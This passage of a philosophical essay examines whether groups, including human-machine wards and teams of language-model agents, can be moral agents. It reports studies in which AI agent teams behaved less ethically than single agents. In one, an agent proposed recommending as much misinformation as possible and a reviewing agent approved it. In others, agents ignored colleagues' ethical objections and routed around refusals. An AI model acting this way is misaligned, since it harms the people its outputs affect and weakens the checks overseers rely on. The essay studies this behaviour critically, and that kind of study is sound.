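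Under the reversed penalties, a company that blundered into a harm would pay more than one that caused it knowingly. This isn't necessarily unfair, because a penalty doesn't have to measure blame. As Morrison and colleagues point out, people train dogs without supposing that dogs are moral agents, and most corporate punishment similarly works by changing incentives. So a company can't escape punishment by avoiding moral agency. A more practical worry, which the essay concedes, is that companies might imitate moral capacity to avoid the extra penalty. The criticism check would help detect this, because an ethics committee that has never changed a policy is probably an imitation.

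Whether the company deserves less *blame* is a separate question. It is to blame for the dismantling, which it carried out while it still understood what it was giving up. The essay reports that the philosopher Niels de Haan would respond to any harms the company causes afterwards by treating it as an object of policy until someone restores its capacity, and only then holding it responsible for the failure.

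That may be premature. Suppose a company could vote next week to reopen its research department. If its directors would still recognize a good reason to do so, and could act on it, the company has kept the general ability and is only refusing to use it. Dismantling the department then makes the company more blameworthy, because it has committed a further wrong without losing any capacity whose loss would excuse it. The company has really lost the ability only if no one with the power to reverse the decision could still recognize a reason to do so. In that case, blame for later harms should fall on the earlier decision and the people who made it, much as we blame a drunk man for starting to drink.

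### Groups of people and machines

Many groups now include machines as well as people. On a hospital ward, nurses, a care robot and a scheduling program may decide together which patients get attention first. Christian Neuhäuser has argued that such *hybrid agents* could be moral agents, and that the machines in them would carry some of the responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä reject this in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*. They argue that robots lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, because engineers made them, and that robots don't gain this autonomy by joining a group. If robots can't be moral agents, they argue, then they can't be partly responsible either.

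Hakli and Mäkelä are probably right that the robot can't bear a share of the responsibility if it can't answer for anything. But it doesn't follow that the ward as a whole isn't responsible. A company's filing system bears no responsibility, yet the company may be responsible partly because the system lets it keep track of complaints. To reject responsible hybrids altogether, they also need their argument that groups lack autonomy because their members control them, and that argument would count against ordinary companies too.

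The checks still work on mixed groups. Suppose the program ranks the patients and a nurse approves each ranking. If replacing the nurse never changes who is seen first, while replacing the program does, her approval has little effect on the decision. Tracing the decision might show that she has only four seconds to look at each list. In that case, she formally has an enacting role but lacks the control that would make it fair to blame her, and the people who designed the arrangement bear more responsibility.

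### Teams of language models

Developers also build teams made up entirely of AI agents, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 compared such teams with single models. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models rate moral dilemmas alone, then had copies of the same model discuss them in pairs or threes for six rounds. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help several, the groups rated the harm as more acceptable, and the odds of a higher rating rose by about 80%. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was caused indirectly, such as by flipping a switch.

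Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes people more sensitive to consequences. The cause varied among the models. Some became more likely to break moral norms in general, while GPT-4.1 became more likely to do so mainly when breaking the norm would do the most good.

The researchers measured the ratings of individual agents, so the results don't show that the groups had moral views of their own. Discussion may have changed each agent's mind, as it does with jurors. To find a group's own judgment, the researchers would have needed a procedure that could produce a verdict the group's members didn't share.

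A group's stance can also go against its members' own leanings. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly picked one agent from a population, told it what all the others currently supported and asked it to choose between two options, A and B. For nearly all the models and topics they tried, the probability of choosing A fitted the formula

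P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their own bias towards A. If β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A about 60% of the time. If 95% of the group supports B, it chooses A only about 4% of the time, so the group goes on supporting B even though every member is biased towards A. In one experiment, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their position to a population of 50. The majority switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 were gone.

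These populations pass the replacement check. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so swapping each of them for a fresh copy would have made no difference. But the populations aren't group agents in any interesting sense. The formula that describes them also describes magnets, which can stay magnetised after the field that magnetised them has gone. To identify a group agent, we therefore need to find a procedure that responds to reasons, as well as persistence through a change of members.

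Teams with assigned roles are closer to companies. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, built an AI consultancy and an AI software team and gave them 12 tasks in which ethics and business goals conflicted. On average, teams built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 met the business goals better than the same model working alone, but did worse on ethics, which for the consultancy meant following the principles Anthropic had published for its models. People who rated 74 consultancy proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' work less ethical, with an average score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.72 for the single agents. The single agent had to simulate a discussion among colleagues before writing its proposal, so discussion alone doesn't explain the difference. GPT models showed no consistent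 gap.

The researchers then ran a version of the replacement check by putting a newer model, Opus 4.5, into the same roles. The table shows the team's ethics score minus the single agent's.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Recommending news articles | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Deciding which patients to treat for sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 |

In the news task, the new members behaved better both alone and together, but the team was still worse than the individual by the same amount, so that part of the misconduct seems to come from how the team is arranged. In the other two tasks the gap almost disappeared, even though the two models' scores hardly differed when they worked alone. Testing the members separately could not have predicted this. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) adds that the number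 of agents also matters, and not in a simple way, so a test on a team of three may not predict how a team of thirty behaves.

Shen and colleagues also traced decisions through the teams' messages. Managers had divided the work into narrow tasks, and agents given these tasks rarely considered ethics. Some agents with broader roles raised objections, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, one agent proposed a strategy that recommended as much misinformation as possible. Another agent reviewed and approved the proposal, although that agent had built a more balanced system itself.

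The ignored emails are a lot like the captains' memos. The agents that objected had made the moral judgment but couldn't affect the final proposal, and the agent that wrote it may never have seen their objections. Dai thinks a language model might meet List and Pettit's first two conditions but is likely to fail the third, since a system that can represent a moral judgment may still lack the control to act on it. A single agent that can refuse a task does seem to have some control, but these teams had less than their members, because when one agent refused, the others just worked around the refusal.

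The criticism check is the hardest to apply, because many AI teams exist for a single task. If someone objected to the misinformation strategy the next day, the team would no longer exist to answer her. The team's operator could rewrite the instructions for the next team, but then the operator rather than the team would have changed the policy. To pass the check, a team would need records that outlast the task, a process for considering complaints about its past work, and the power to revise its own instructions in response.
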